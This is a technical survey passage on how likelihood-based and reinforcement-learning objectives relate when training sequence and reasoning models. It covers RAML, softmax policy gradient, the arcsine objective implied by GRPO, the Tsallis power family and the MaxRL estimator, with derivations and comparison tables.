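When a training set includes a reference output for every input, maximum likelihood treats every other output as equally wrong. A translation with one wrong word gets no more credit than random text. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, addressed this by spreading the training target over nearby outputs. Their reward r(y) measures how similar y is to the reference, for example as minus the number of word changes that separate them. The target distribution is

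T(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where β is again the temperature and Z the normalising constant. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) samples outputs from T and trains the model on them as if they were references. As β goes to zero, T puts all its probability on the reference and RAML becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning has the same optimum. With H for entropy, the two objectives are

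E[r] + β H(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖T) for reinforcement learning,

Σ T(y) log π(y) = −H(T) − KL(T‖π) for RAML.

Since Z and H(T) do not depend on the model, both methods minimise a KL divergence between the model and T, but in opposite orders. (KL-regularised reinforcement learning has the same form, with the reference model's probabilities multiplying the exponential.)

Suppose the only possible outputs are the reference translation, one with a single wrong word and one with three wrong words. The table compares two imperfect models at β = 1.

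| | Reward | Target T | Concentrated model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.705 | 0.98 | 0.333 |
| One wrong word | −1 | 0.260 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| Three wrong words | −3 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| KL(T‖model), minimised by RAML | | | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| KL(model‖T), minimised by RL | | | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The even model does better on RAML's measure because the concentrated model hardly ever produces the near miss, which has a quarter of the probability under T. The even model does worse on the reinforcement learning measure because it produces a bad translation a third of the time. Norouzi and colleagues write the gap between the two objectives as a difference between two variances, and this gap shrinks as the temperature rises.

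They optimised the RAML objective because T is much easier to sample from than the model's own distribution is to learn from. T does not change during training, and sampling from it requires no output from the model. If a new model produces the reference translation once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning needs about a thousand samples to produce it once, while RAML at β = 1 trains on it 70% of the time in this example. To sample from T, Norouzi and colleagues first drew a number of edits, with probabilities that accounted for how many sentences are at each edit distance from the reference, and then made that many random changes to the reference.

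On TIMIT, a benchmark for transcribing individual speech sounds, RAML cut the test error rate from 22.2% to 19.9%, averaged over four runs. The best temperature was 0.9, which altered almost every training target, often in five to nine places for a sequence of length 20. On English-to-French translation, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose only from 36.5 to 36.9.

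RAML needs a complete reference output and a useful measure of distance from it. If a maths problem comes with only a final answer, the target distribution would have to cover every rationale that reaches that answer, and no one knows how to sample from it directly. RAML also never trains the model on its own outputs. In training, the model predicts each token from text near the reference, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

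### Softmax policy gradient

Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, wanted training samples that depend on both the reward and the model. They replaced the expected reward with

log E[exp(r(y))],

where the average is over the model's own outputs. This is Dayan and Hinton's objective with exp(r) in place of r. Its gradient is the average of the score function ∇log π under a distribution proportional to π(y) exp(r(y)), which favours outputs that are both probable and good. It is also the log-probability of optimality from the control-as-inference framework at β = 1, up to a constant. Here, however, the probability belongs to the model in training, so training can raise it.

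For pass/fail tasks, this objective lies between expected reward and log-likelihood. If we divide the 0/1 reward by a temperature β, the gradient is ∇p times a weight that shrinks as p grows. The weight on a problem the model almost never solves is exp(1/β) times the weight on one it almost always solves. At β = 1 this ratio is only about 2.7. The ratio tends to 1 as β grows, which gives expected reward, and increases without limit as β goes to zero, which gives log-likelihood.

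Ding and Soricut had graded rewards and could not sample from their distribution exactly, so they built each output one token at a time. For each token, they chose at random between taking the word that most improves the reward and sampling a word from the model. Suppose the reference caption is "a man is sitting in the park" and the model produces "in" after "a man is". The next word that most improves the reward is then "the", because "in the" occurs in the reference. The model thus learns how to continue after its own departure from the reference. Only the words chosen by reward count towards the loss, and if no words are sampled from the model, the method is ordinary maximum likelihood.

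For news headlines, maximum likelihood scored 35.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries. RAML scored 36.4, and softmax policy gradient scored 37.8 with the model generating 40% of the words. For image captions, maximum likelihood scored 0.94 on CIDEr, another overlap measure, while RAML scored 0.97 and softmax policy gradient scored 1.01. An ordinary policy gradient failed to train a meaningful model from scratch or to improve one already trained by maximum likelihood. That comparison was weak because Ding and Soricut ran the policy gradient without a baseline or any other means of reducing noise.

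### Programs that succeed for the wrong reason

All of this work on text had reference outputs available. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studied a task without them, so its setting is the closest of these to training a reasoning model on final answers. The model read instructions, such as one telling a man in a yellow hat to stand to the left of a woman in blue, and wrote a short program to carry them out. The training data gave the correct final arrangement of the people but not the program, so the program corresponds to the rationale.

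Guu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with maximum marginal likelihood, which means maximising log p when p is a sum over hidden variables. Both objectives depend on an example only through p. The only difference, they observed, is that reinforcement learning maximises the sum of p over examples, while marginal likelihood maximises the product. Both gradients raise the log-probability of successful programs, but with different weights. Reinforcement learning weights each program by its current probability, so the weights for an example add up to p, whereas in marginal likelihood they add up to 1.

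Neither weighting distinguishes a correct program from a spurious one, which reaches the right arrangement by accident. In the example above, moving "the person in the red shirt" to position 1 happens to give the right result. Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 successful programs per example on average, almost all of them spurious. Short programs start with much higher probability than long ones. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives 99% of the gradient under either objective, and training can widen the gap between them.

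Their compromise raises each successful program's marginal-likelihood weight to a power ρ between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. At ρ = 1 this is marginal likelihood. At ρ = 0.25, the spurious program's share falls from 99% to 76%, and at ρ = 0 both programs receive 50%. They called the rule "meritocratic" because any program that earns reward gets similar credit. For ρ above zero, the update is the gradient of (1/ρ) log Σ π(z | x)^ρ, summed over the successful programs z. It therefore changes the direction of the gradient for a single example, which reweighting whole examples cannot do.

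The experiments used three sets of instructions called Alchemy, Tangrams and Scene. The table gives the percentage of final arrangements the model got right after five instructions. Each figure is the median of five runs with the same search method.

| Weighting of successful programs | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (ρ = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
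| ρ = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| ρ = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weights helped considerably on Scene, which has the most complex programs, and hurt on Tangrams. The near-zero scores for reinforcement learning come from combining its weights with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step. A randomly initialised model gives successful programs very little probability, so the weights for most examples are probably tiny at first. Guu and colleagues also ran REINFORCE in the usual way, sampling programs and sometimes choosing a token at random, and it scored 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%. Marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search scored 47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5%. So neither objective was clearly better once each had a suitable way of finding programs.

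Adding randomness to beam search also raised accuracy on Scene, from 20.1% to 35.7% when a quarter of the choices were random. The full method, which combined randomised search with a tuned ρ, reached 52.9%, 37.1% and 46.2%.

A model could reach a higher likelihood and still produce the wrong program for an instruction. On one training example, the model trained using marginal likelihood with beam search reached a higher p than the full method, but put 89% of its probability on a single spurious program. At test time, its programs referred to people only by their position in the row and never by their shirts or hats.

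*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) compares both objectives with a third, maximum margin reward. This method uses the highest-scoring successful program found by the search as its reference, so if that program is spurious, the model would learn to imitate only that program.

### Sliding from one method to another

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, put several of these methods into one formula. They introduce a distribution A over outputs and maximise

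E_A[R(y)] − κ KL(A‖π) + β H(A),

where R is a reward, κ controls how close A stays to the model, and β rewards A for being spread out. As in EM, training alternates between two steps. The best A for the current model is

A(y) ∝ exp((κ log π(y) + R(y))/(κ + β)),

and the model then learns by maximum likelihood on outputs drawn from A. Different settings recover different methods:

| Method | Reward R | κ | β | Distribution A |
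|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 for the reference, −∞ for everything else | near 0 | 1 | The reference only |
| RAML | Task score | near 0 | Temperature | Proportional to exp(R/β) |
| Softmax policy gradient | Task score | 1 | 0 | Proportional to π exp(R) |

Tan and colleagues recover the ordinary policy gradient at κ = 1 and β = 0, but only with what they call "moderate approximation". A is a probability distribution for each input, so its weights sum to 1, whereas the weights in the expected-reward gradient sum to p on a pass/fail task. The match is close when the rewards are small, because exp(R) is then approximately 1 + R. The 1 contributes nothing because the score function averages to zero, which leaves R ∇log π.

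Tan and colleagues used the formula to design a training schedule that began near maximum likelihood and moved gradually towards softmax policy gradient. They chose this order because maximum likelihood is efficient but trains the model only on the references, while methods that sample from the model explore more widely but mostly find poor outputs at first. They drew each token from the reference, the task reward or the model, and reduced the reference's share as training went on.

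On German-to-English translation, this schedule averaged 33.35 BLEU over five runs, compared with 31.99 for maximum likelihood, 32.51 for RAML and 32.23 for self-critical training, a form of policy gradient. On summarisation, it scored 36.72 on ROUGE-1, compared with 36.11 for maximum likelihood. Its lead over the best competing method there was 0.13, less than the reported spread of 0.29 between runs. On three simulated control tasks in which an agent learns from expert demonstrations, it generally improved on a standard imitation method, especially when the agent had only one or four demonstrations.

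Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization*, kept RAML's target T and interpolated between the two orders of KL divergence. The α-divergence is

D = (1 − Σ π(y)^α T(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1−α)).

The α-divergence between the model π and the target T tends to KL(T‖π), the RAML objective, as α goes to 0, and to KL(π‖T), the entropy-regularised reward objective, as α goes to 1. For α between 0 and 1, the weight on each output's score function is proportional to π(y)^α T(y)^(1−α), a weighted geometric average of the model's probability and the target's. If the target gives an output probability 0.81 and the model gives it 0.0001, this average is 0.009 at α = 0.5, which is 90 times the model's probability and one ninetieth of the target's.

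On a German-to-English dataset, α = 0.5 scored 28.49 BLEU, against 28.35 for RAML and 28.26 for maximum likelihood. When the model took the most probable word at each step, the scores were 28.02, 27.50 and 27.96. Koyamada and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs, so gains this small are weak evidence that an intermediate α works better than RAML or maximum likelihood. *APO* (2025) also uses the α-divergence, for preference optimisation, but its α runs in the opposite direction.

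### What these families vary

These interpolations change the distribution that the model is trained to match, the order of the divergence, or both. Only some of them include the original objectives as exact special cases.

| Family | What varies | Expected reward | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norouzi and colleagues | Spread of the target | Not included | As β → 0 |
| Tan and colleagues | Reward and two weights, which set the target | By approximation | Exact, if other outputs have reward −∞ |
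| Koyamada and colleagues | Order of the divergence and spread of the target | As α → 1 and then β → 0 | As α → 0 and then β → 0 |

The power family of Lin and Ie keeps the direction of each input's gradient fixed and varies only its size, and its gradient formula gives both expected reward and log-likelihood exactly. The α-divergence leads to the same family in one special case. Suppose we compare distributions over final answers, and the target puts all its probability on the single correct answer. The sum in the formula for D is then just p^α, and multiplying D by (1−α) leaves

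(1 − p^α)/α,

which is 1 − p at α = 1 and tends to −log p as α goes to 0. This is Lin and Ie's loss with exponent q = 1 − α. Koyamada and colleagues, who were training translation systems, used a target spread over many altered sentences, for which the formula does not simplify in this way.

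## One gradient direction, many weights

The loss (1 − p^α)/α depends on an input only through the success probability p. The same is true of p itself, of log p and, under simplifying assumptions, of the quantity that GRPO maximises. All of these objectives have the form E[h(p)], where h is an increasing function and the average runs over inputs. The chain rule gives their gradient:

∇E[h(p)] = E[h′(p) ∇p].

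For each input, ∇p is the gradient of expected reward. The multiplier h′(p) is the weight function w(p), and it is positive because h is increasing. So for a single input, the gradients of all these objectives point in the same direction and differ only in size. Expected reward has h(p) = p and a weight of 1. Log-likelihood has h(p) = log p and a weight of 1/p.

If there were only one input to learn, the choice of h would hardly matter. Lin and Ie note that, with very small steps, training would take the same path through the parameters under every objective, only at different speeds. With many inputs sharing the same parameters, a change that helps one may hurt another, and the weights determine which inputs count most. Giving an input a weight of 10 has the same average effect as including it ten times as often in the training data. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly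 describes weighting as control over the distribution of inputs.

### From an algorithm to its objective

Reinforcement learning algorithms for language models rarely mention h. They sample M rollouts for an input, assign each one a number Z known as its advantage, and move the parameters along the average of Z ∇log π. Davis and Recht show how to recover h from the advantages. Suppose Z depends only on whether the rollout is correct and on s, the number of correct rollouts among the other M − 1. Let b be the advantage of a correct rollout and a that of an incorrect one, for a given s. Then

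E[Z ∇log π] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) + a Σ ∇π(y | x) = (b − a) ∇p,

where the first sum runs over correct outputs and the second over incorrect ones. The correct probabilities add up to p and the incorrect ones to 1 − p, so the two sums are ∇p and −∇p. The weight w(p) is the average of b − a over the possible values of s, and integrating it gives h.

REINFORCE sets b = 1 and a = 0, so its weight is 1 and h(p) = p. Using the mean reward of the other rollouts as a baseline lowers a and b by the same amount, so the weight is still 1.

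Rejection sampling discards the incorrect rollouts and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Suppose it keeps drawing until it has a fixed number of correct rollouts. The average score function of a correct rollout is

Σ π ∇log π / p = ∇p / p = ∇log p,

with the sum over correct outputs, so this procedure follows the log-likelihood gradient exactly. It is expensive on hard problems: at p = 0.001, each correct rollout takes about a thousand attempts. The more practical version draws a fixed number of rollouts, averages over the correct ones and skips the input if there are none. Davis and Recht prove that its h approaches log p, apart from a constant, as the number of rollouts grows. (With a fixed number of rollouts, h is a truncated series for the logarithm.)

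One can also start from h and construct the algorithm. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) does this by subtracting the observed success rate from each reward and multiplying the result by h′ at that success rate. For example, the objective for pass@8 is h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^8, which gives the weight h′(p) = 8(1 − p)^7. This weight is about 7.5 for a problem with p = 0.01 but only 0.06 for one with p = 0.5, because eight attempts at the second problem almost always include a success already.

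### The objective behind GRPO

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Its objective is simplest in an idealised form, with the true mean p and the true standard deviation √(p(1−p)) in place of the group's own. The advantages are then

b = (1 − p)/√(p(1−p)) for a correct rollout,

a = −p/√(p(1−p)) for an incorrect one.

The difference b − a is 1/√(p(1−p)). To find h, we need a function with this derivative, and 2 arcsin √p is one:

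d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 × 1/√(1−p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p)).

Idealised GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1. Davis and Recht published this result in October 2025, as did Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Mroueh had already derived the two advantages in March 2025, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. That paper's formula for how the success probability evolves contains their difference, but Mroueh did not identify the arcsine objective.

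Mroueh interprets GRPO as penalising wrong answers more than it reinforces right ones when p is above 0.5, and doing the reverse when p is below 0.5. This holds for individual rollouts. At p = 0.9, a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.33 and an incorrect one has −3. But correct rollouts are nine times as common, so the two groups carry equal total weight. The average gradient depends only on b − a, so shifting the emphasis from rewarding successes to punishing failures can change the gradient's noise but not the objective.

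Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that statisticians already used the arcsine to keep the standard deviation of an estimated proportion roughly constant. If we estimate p from M rollouts, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/M), which is largest at p = 0.5. If we transform the estimate with 2 arcsin √p, its standard deviation becomes roughly 1/√M whatever the value of p. With 100 rollouts, this is about 0.1 for easy and hard problems alike, although the approximation is poor when p is close to 0 or 1. Whether this makes training more stable is an open question.

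GRPO's weight is symmetrical around p = 0.5. It is about 10 at p = 0.01, 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 again at p = 0.99, so a problem that the model almost always solves gets as much weight as one it almost never solves. The log-likelihood weight instead keeps falling towards 1 as p rises.

A large weight can still give a small gradient, because ∇p tends to shrink as p approaches 1. In the one-parameter logistic model, where ∇p is p(1−p), the weighted gradients are as follows.

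| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, idealised | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Here GRPO gives easy problems no more weight than moderate ones, but ten times as much weight as the other two objectives give them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that when the training set contains many easy problems, this extra weight contributes to the drop in pass@k that often follows GRPO training.

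Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p removes the rise near p = 1. The weight becomes √((1−p)/p), which is still about 10 at p = 0.01 but only 0.1 at p = 0.99. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this corresponds to maximising arcsin √p + √(p(1−p)). They treat it as effectively equivalent to the prioritised sampling used to train the language model Kimi 1.5. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the rise steeper. Davis and Recht note that h is then close to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), whose weight is about 101 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99.

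### How far real GRPO departs from the ideal

With a realistic number of rollouts, GRPO favours hard problems much less than the arcsine would imply. Davis and Recht's formula for the average of b − a gives the exact weight for a finite group. With 16 rollouts, the weight is about 3.7 at p = 0.01, compared with 10 under the arcsine, and about 1.9 at p = 0.5, compared with 2. The harder problem therefore gets about twice the weight of the moderate one, rather than five times.

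The reason is that 85% of groups at p = 0.01 contain no correct rollout, so all the rewards equal the mean and the update is zero. When a group contains exactly one success, that rollout's advantage is √15, or 3.9, however small p is. The weight of a group of M rollouts cannot exceed √(M − 1) as p approaches zero. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. As this constant grows, h becomes more like p.

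The derivation also assumes a single update from each batch of rollouts. In practice, GRPO often reuses a batch for several updates, limits ("clips") how far each output's probability can move during those updates, and adds a KL penalty towards a reference model. Thrampoulidis and colleagues stress that the arcsine is the objective only without these additions.

Mroueh analysed an opposite extreme, in which each round fixes the advantages and then optimises completely, with the KL penalty but without clipping. The odds of success after each round are

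reference odds × exp(w(p)/β),

where p is the success probability from the previous round and w(p) is GRPO's weight, which replaces the 1 in the factor exp(1/β) for ordinary 0/1 rewards. Suppose the reference model succeeds with probability 0.01 and β = 5. The first round raises p to 0.070. The weight is now smaller, so the next round lowers p to 0.022, and after a few more swings p settles near 0.03. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be 0.012.

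Mroueh proves that any value at which p settles is higher than the reference model's success probability, as long as that probability is neither 0 nor 1. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, GRPO raised the average success rate on grade-school maths problems from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate oscillated on some problems, as the formula allows, and barely changed on problems that the reference model never solved.

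### The power family

Idealised GRPO lies between expected reward and log-likelihood when p is small, since its weight is then close to 1/√p. Lin and Ie define a family that covers the whole range with one number, the exponent q. They replace the logarithm in the log-likelihood objective with the Tsallis q-logarithm,

ln_q(p) = (p^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q),

and define ln_1(p) as the ordinary logarithm, because p^(1−q) is approximately 1 + (1−q) log p when q is close to 1. The loss for each input, −ln_q(p), is the same as (1 − p^α)/α with α = 1 − q, and q runs from 0 to 1.

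The q-logarithm comes from physics. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) recounts that Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalised entropy in 1988 for systems with strong correlations between their parts. The entropy of two independent parts of such a system is not the sum of their entropies. Similarly, the q-logarithm does not turn products into sums when q is less than 1. The sum of log p over a set of problems is the log-probability that one rollout per problem gets every problem right, but the sum of ln_q(p) has no such meaning for these values of q.

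Lowering q below 1 also bounds the loss. As p falls to zero, the loss approaches 1/(1 − q), which is 1 at q = 0, 2 at q = 0.5 and 4 at q = 0.75. At q = 1, the loss grows without limit as p falls to zero.

The gradient follows from two facts: the derivative of ln_q(p) with respect to p is p^(−q), and ∇log p = ∇p / p. Hence

∇ln_q(p) = p^(−q) ∇p

= p^(−q) × p ∇log p

= p^(1−q) ∇log p.

The first line is the expected-reward gradient multiplied by p^(−q), which amplifies it. The last is the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), which reduces it. For a problem with p = 0.01 and q = 0.75, multiplying the expected-reward gradient by 31.6 gives the same result as multiplying the log-likelihood gradient by 0.316. Lin and Ie build a different training method on each form.

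The next table compares the weights. Because the learning rate sets the overall scale, the last column is the most informative.

| Objective | w(p) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Weight at 0.01 ÷ weight at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (q = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| q = 0.5 | 1/√p | 1.4 | 10 | 7 |
| q = 0.75 | p^(−0.75) | 1.7 | 32 | 19 |
| Log-likelihood (q = 1) | 1/p | 2 | 100 | 50 |

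Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already listed the objectives p^c/c, for any positive c, as an example of their recipe. With c = 1 − q, these equal Lin and Ie's objectives apart from a constant. The p^c/c family excludes log-likelihood, which would need c = 0, but it includes values of c above 1, which give easy problems more weight than hard ones.

For labelled data without hidden reasoning, Lin and Ie trace this loss to two earlier methods. Ferrari and Yang's Lq-likelihood (2010) limits the influence of outliers, and Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy (2018) is used to train classifiers when some labels are wrong. Applying the loss to a success probability summed over hidden rationales is new, and in that setting it connects likelihood with reinforcement learning.

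### What each exponent favours

If every problem has one consistent answer and the model is flexible enough, all these objectives have the same optimum, p = 1 on every problem. Their optima differ when the model can't fit all the training examples at once.

This happens, for example, when the data give different answers to the same question. Suppose 60% of the examples give answer A, 30% give B and 10% give C, and each example counts as a success only if the model reproduces its own answer. Let f be the frequency of an answer in the data and m the model's probability for it. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot reduce the average loss, so f × m^(−q) must be equal for all the answers. This gives

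m ∝ f^(1/q).

In other words, the frequencies are raised to the power 1/q and rescaled to add up to 1. Physicists call the result an escort distribution.

| Exponent q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log-likelihood) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0 (expected reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Log-likelihood is the only member of the family that reproduces the frequencies in the data. Maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the most common answer, A, because always answering A matches 60% of the examples, whereas answering in proportion to the frequencies matches only 46%. Lin and Ie liken q to the temperature setting used when sampling from a language model, which sharpens a distribution in the same way. The sharpening is useful if B and C are errors, but it discards them even if they are legitimate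 alternatives.

The objectives also differ when a model must trade success on one problem against success on another. For any q above zero, the loss is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average p. The two are equal only when p is the same for every problem. Lin and Ie call this a dispersion penalty.

To see how large the penalty is, take a model that solves one problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. A second model that solves both problems with equal probability would have the same average loss if that probability were 0.5 under expected reward (the plain average), 0.4 at q = 0.5, 0.35 at q = 0.75 and 0.3 under log-likelihood.

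GRPO's implied objective, 2 arcsin √p, does not penalise dispersion consistently. Its weight falls as p rises to 0.5 and increases afterwards, so the objective penalises uneven success among hard problems and rewards it among easy ones. For example, its average is 2.46 when two problems are solved with probabilities 1 and 0.6, but 2.21 when both are solved with probability 0.8. Expected reward is the same in both cases, and every member of the power family with q above zero scores the even result higher.

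### Why a larger learning rate is not enough

High values of q make gradients larger, but raising the learning rate does not have the same effect. The learning rate multiplies the sum of the gradients from all the inputs in a batch, so it cannot change their relative sizes.

Consider one parameter shared by a moderate problem with p = 0.5 and a hard one with p = 0.01. Suppose that increasing the parameter raises p for the moderate problem at a rate of 0.1 and lowers it for the hard problem at a rate of 0.01. The combined gradients are:

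- **Expected reward:** 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09
- **GRPO, idealised:** 2 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.1
- **q = 0.75:** 1.7 × 0.1 − 32 × 0.01 = −0.15
- **Log-likelihood:** 2 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.8

Expected reward and GRPO increase the parameter, while the other two objectives decrease it. Multiplying 0.09 by a positive learning rate can't make it negative, so tuning the learning rate can't remove this difference in direction.

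The same limit applies to Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's typical size. This gives every parameter its own step size, but Adam receives only the combined gradient, which doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

Adam cancels most of the amplification that all problems share. Lin and Ie trained Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, without task instructions and estimated that p was at most 10^−8 for every problem in the first batch. At p = 10^−9 and q = 0.75, the weight is 5.6 million. If every problem had this p, the weight would barely change Adam's steps. But a problem with p = 10^−12 would have a weight 178 times larger than the others, and Adam would preserve that ratio.

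### Weights that depend on more than p

The form E[h(p)] does not cover every way of weighting. The meritocratic rule of Guu and colleagues changes the direction of an input's gradient. CurveRL, a method from Sun and colleagues, keeps the direction but lets an input's weight depend on how its p compares with the values for other inputs. A problem with p = 0.1 can therefore receive a different weight in a training set of mostly easy problems than in one of mostly hard problems. Its weight can also change during training while its own p stays the same, because the model has improved on the other problems.

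## Estimating the weight from counts of correct rollouts

Weighting a problem by 1/p requires knowing p, but a verifier only marks each of a few sampled rollouts right or wrong. One can estimate p by the observed success rate K/N, where K of the N rollouts are correct, but this estimate is poor for hard problems. If p = 0.01 and N = 16, the observed rate is zero 85% of the time, and otherwise it is at least 1/16, which is over six times too high. Training with this rate still has an exact interpretation. The updates maximise a truncated log-likelihood that approaches the full one as N grows.

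### The logarithm as a sum of pass@k terms

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called MaxRL, which starts from the standard power series for the logarithm:

log p = −Σ (1−p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Since (1−p)^k is 1 − pass@k, differentiating each term gives

∇log p = Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k = Σ (1−p)^(k−1) ∇p.

The log-likelihood gradient is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Expected reward keeps only the pass@1 term. MaxRL keeps the first T terms, and adding up the geometric series gives its weight function:

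w(p) = 1 + (1−p) + … + (1−p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1−p)^T) / p.

| Terms kept | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (expected reward) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 16 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| T = 128 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 72.4 | 120 |
| T = 1,024 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100 | 641 |
| T infinite (log-likelihood) | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The weight is close to 1/p when p is well above 1/T, and it levels off at T when p is well below 1/T. With 16 terms, a problem with p = 0.001 gets hardly more weight than one with p = 0.01. As p approaches 0, the truncated objective falls only to −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16), or about −3.4, whereas log p falls without limit.

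### Dividing by the number of successes

One could estimate each pass@k gradient separately and add up the results, but a much simpler estimator has the same average. Write r for a rollout's 0/1 reward and S for its score function. Rejection sampling follows the log-likelihood gradient because the average of S over correct rollouts is ∇log p. MaxRL samples a fixed number of rollouts, N, and averages the score functions of the correct ones:

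(1/K) Σ r S if K is at least 1, and zero if K = 0.

This estimator is unbiased for the truncated objective with T = N, and the proof is short. If at least one rollout is correct, the correct ones are independent draws from the model's distribution over correct rollouts, so their average score function has mean ∇log p. The chance of at least one correct rollout is 1 − (1−p)^N, and otherwise the estimate is zero. The overall mean is therefore

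(1 − (1−p)^N) × ∇p / p,

which is the MaxRL weight for T = N multiplied by ∇p. With two rollouts and p = 0.5, for example, the chance of a success is 0.75 and ∇log p is 2∇p, so the mean is 1.5∇p. The first two terms of the series, 1 and 0.5, add up to the same figure.

REINFORCE uses the same sum but divides it by N. If one of 16 rollouts is correct, the REINFORCE update is a sixteenth of that rollout's score function, and the MaxRL update is the full score function. If all 16 are correct, the two updates are identical.

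The divisor also changes the effect of sampling more rollouts. In REINFORCE, more rollouts give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, whereas in MaxRL they also change the objective by adding terms to the series. Two MaxRL runs that differ only in the number of rollouts therefore maximise different functions of p.

The procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, with the correct answer as the observed event and the rollout that produced it as the hidden variable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* notes that sampling until a success appears would give a Monte Carlo version of expectation-maximisation. MaxRL instead fixes the number of rollouts, so it optimises the truncated objective.

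### The MaxRL algorithm

Averaging over a few correct rollouts is noisy, and a baseline can reduce the noise. The usual proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged does not apply here, because the divisor K depends on every rollout in the group. MaxRL instead subtracts the average score function of all N rollouts, which has mean zero. With r̄ = K/N for the group's mean reward, the estimate becomes

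Σ (r/K − 1/N) S = (1/N) Σ ((r − r̄)/r̄) S.

The whole algorithm is then as follows:

1. Sample N rollouts for each problem in the batch and have the verifier mark them.
2. Compute the mean reward r̄ for each problem.
3. If r̄ is above zero, give each rollout the advantage (r − r̄)/r̄. Otherwise, give every rollout an advantage of zero.
4. Average advantage × score function over the rollouts and then over the problems, and update the parameters.

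Only one line of an existing GRPO program has to change, so that it divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. The next table compares the advantages for groups of 16 rollouts. Each cell gives the advantage of a correct rollout, followed by that of an incorrect one. RLOO, a common form of REINFORCE, subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts without rescaling the result.

| Correct rollouts | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL |
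|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 1 and −0.07 | 3.87 and −0.26 | 15 and −1 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.53 and −0.53 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.07 and −1 | 0.26 and −3.87 | 0.07 and −1 |

MaxRL's advantages equal GRPO's when half the rollouts are correct. They are nearly four times as large as GRPO's when only one rollout is correct, and just over a quarter as large when only one is incorrect.

The divisor has to be the mean reward of each problem's own group of rollouts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* mentions an earlier method that divides by the mean reward of the whole batch. That scales every problem in the batch by the same number, much like changing the learning rate, so it does not give hard problems more weight.

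Setting the advantages to zero when every rollout fails removes one term from the series. The subtracted average has mean zero only if we count every group, including those with no success. In an all-failure group, each score function averages

∇log(1−p) = −∇p / (1−p).

A group has no correct rollouts with probability (1−p)^N. Subtracting the average score function in these groups would add (1−p)^(N−1) ∇p to the mean update, which is the last term of the series for T = N. The practical algorithm omits this subtraction, so it is unbiased for T = N − 1. With 16 rollouts and p = 0.01, its weight is 14.0 instead of 14.9. With two rollouts, only the first term remains, so the algorithm maximises expected reward.

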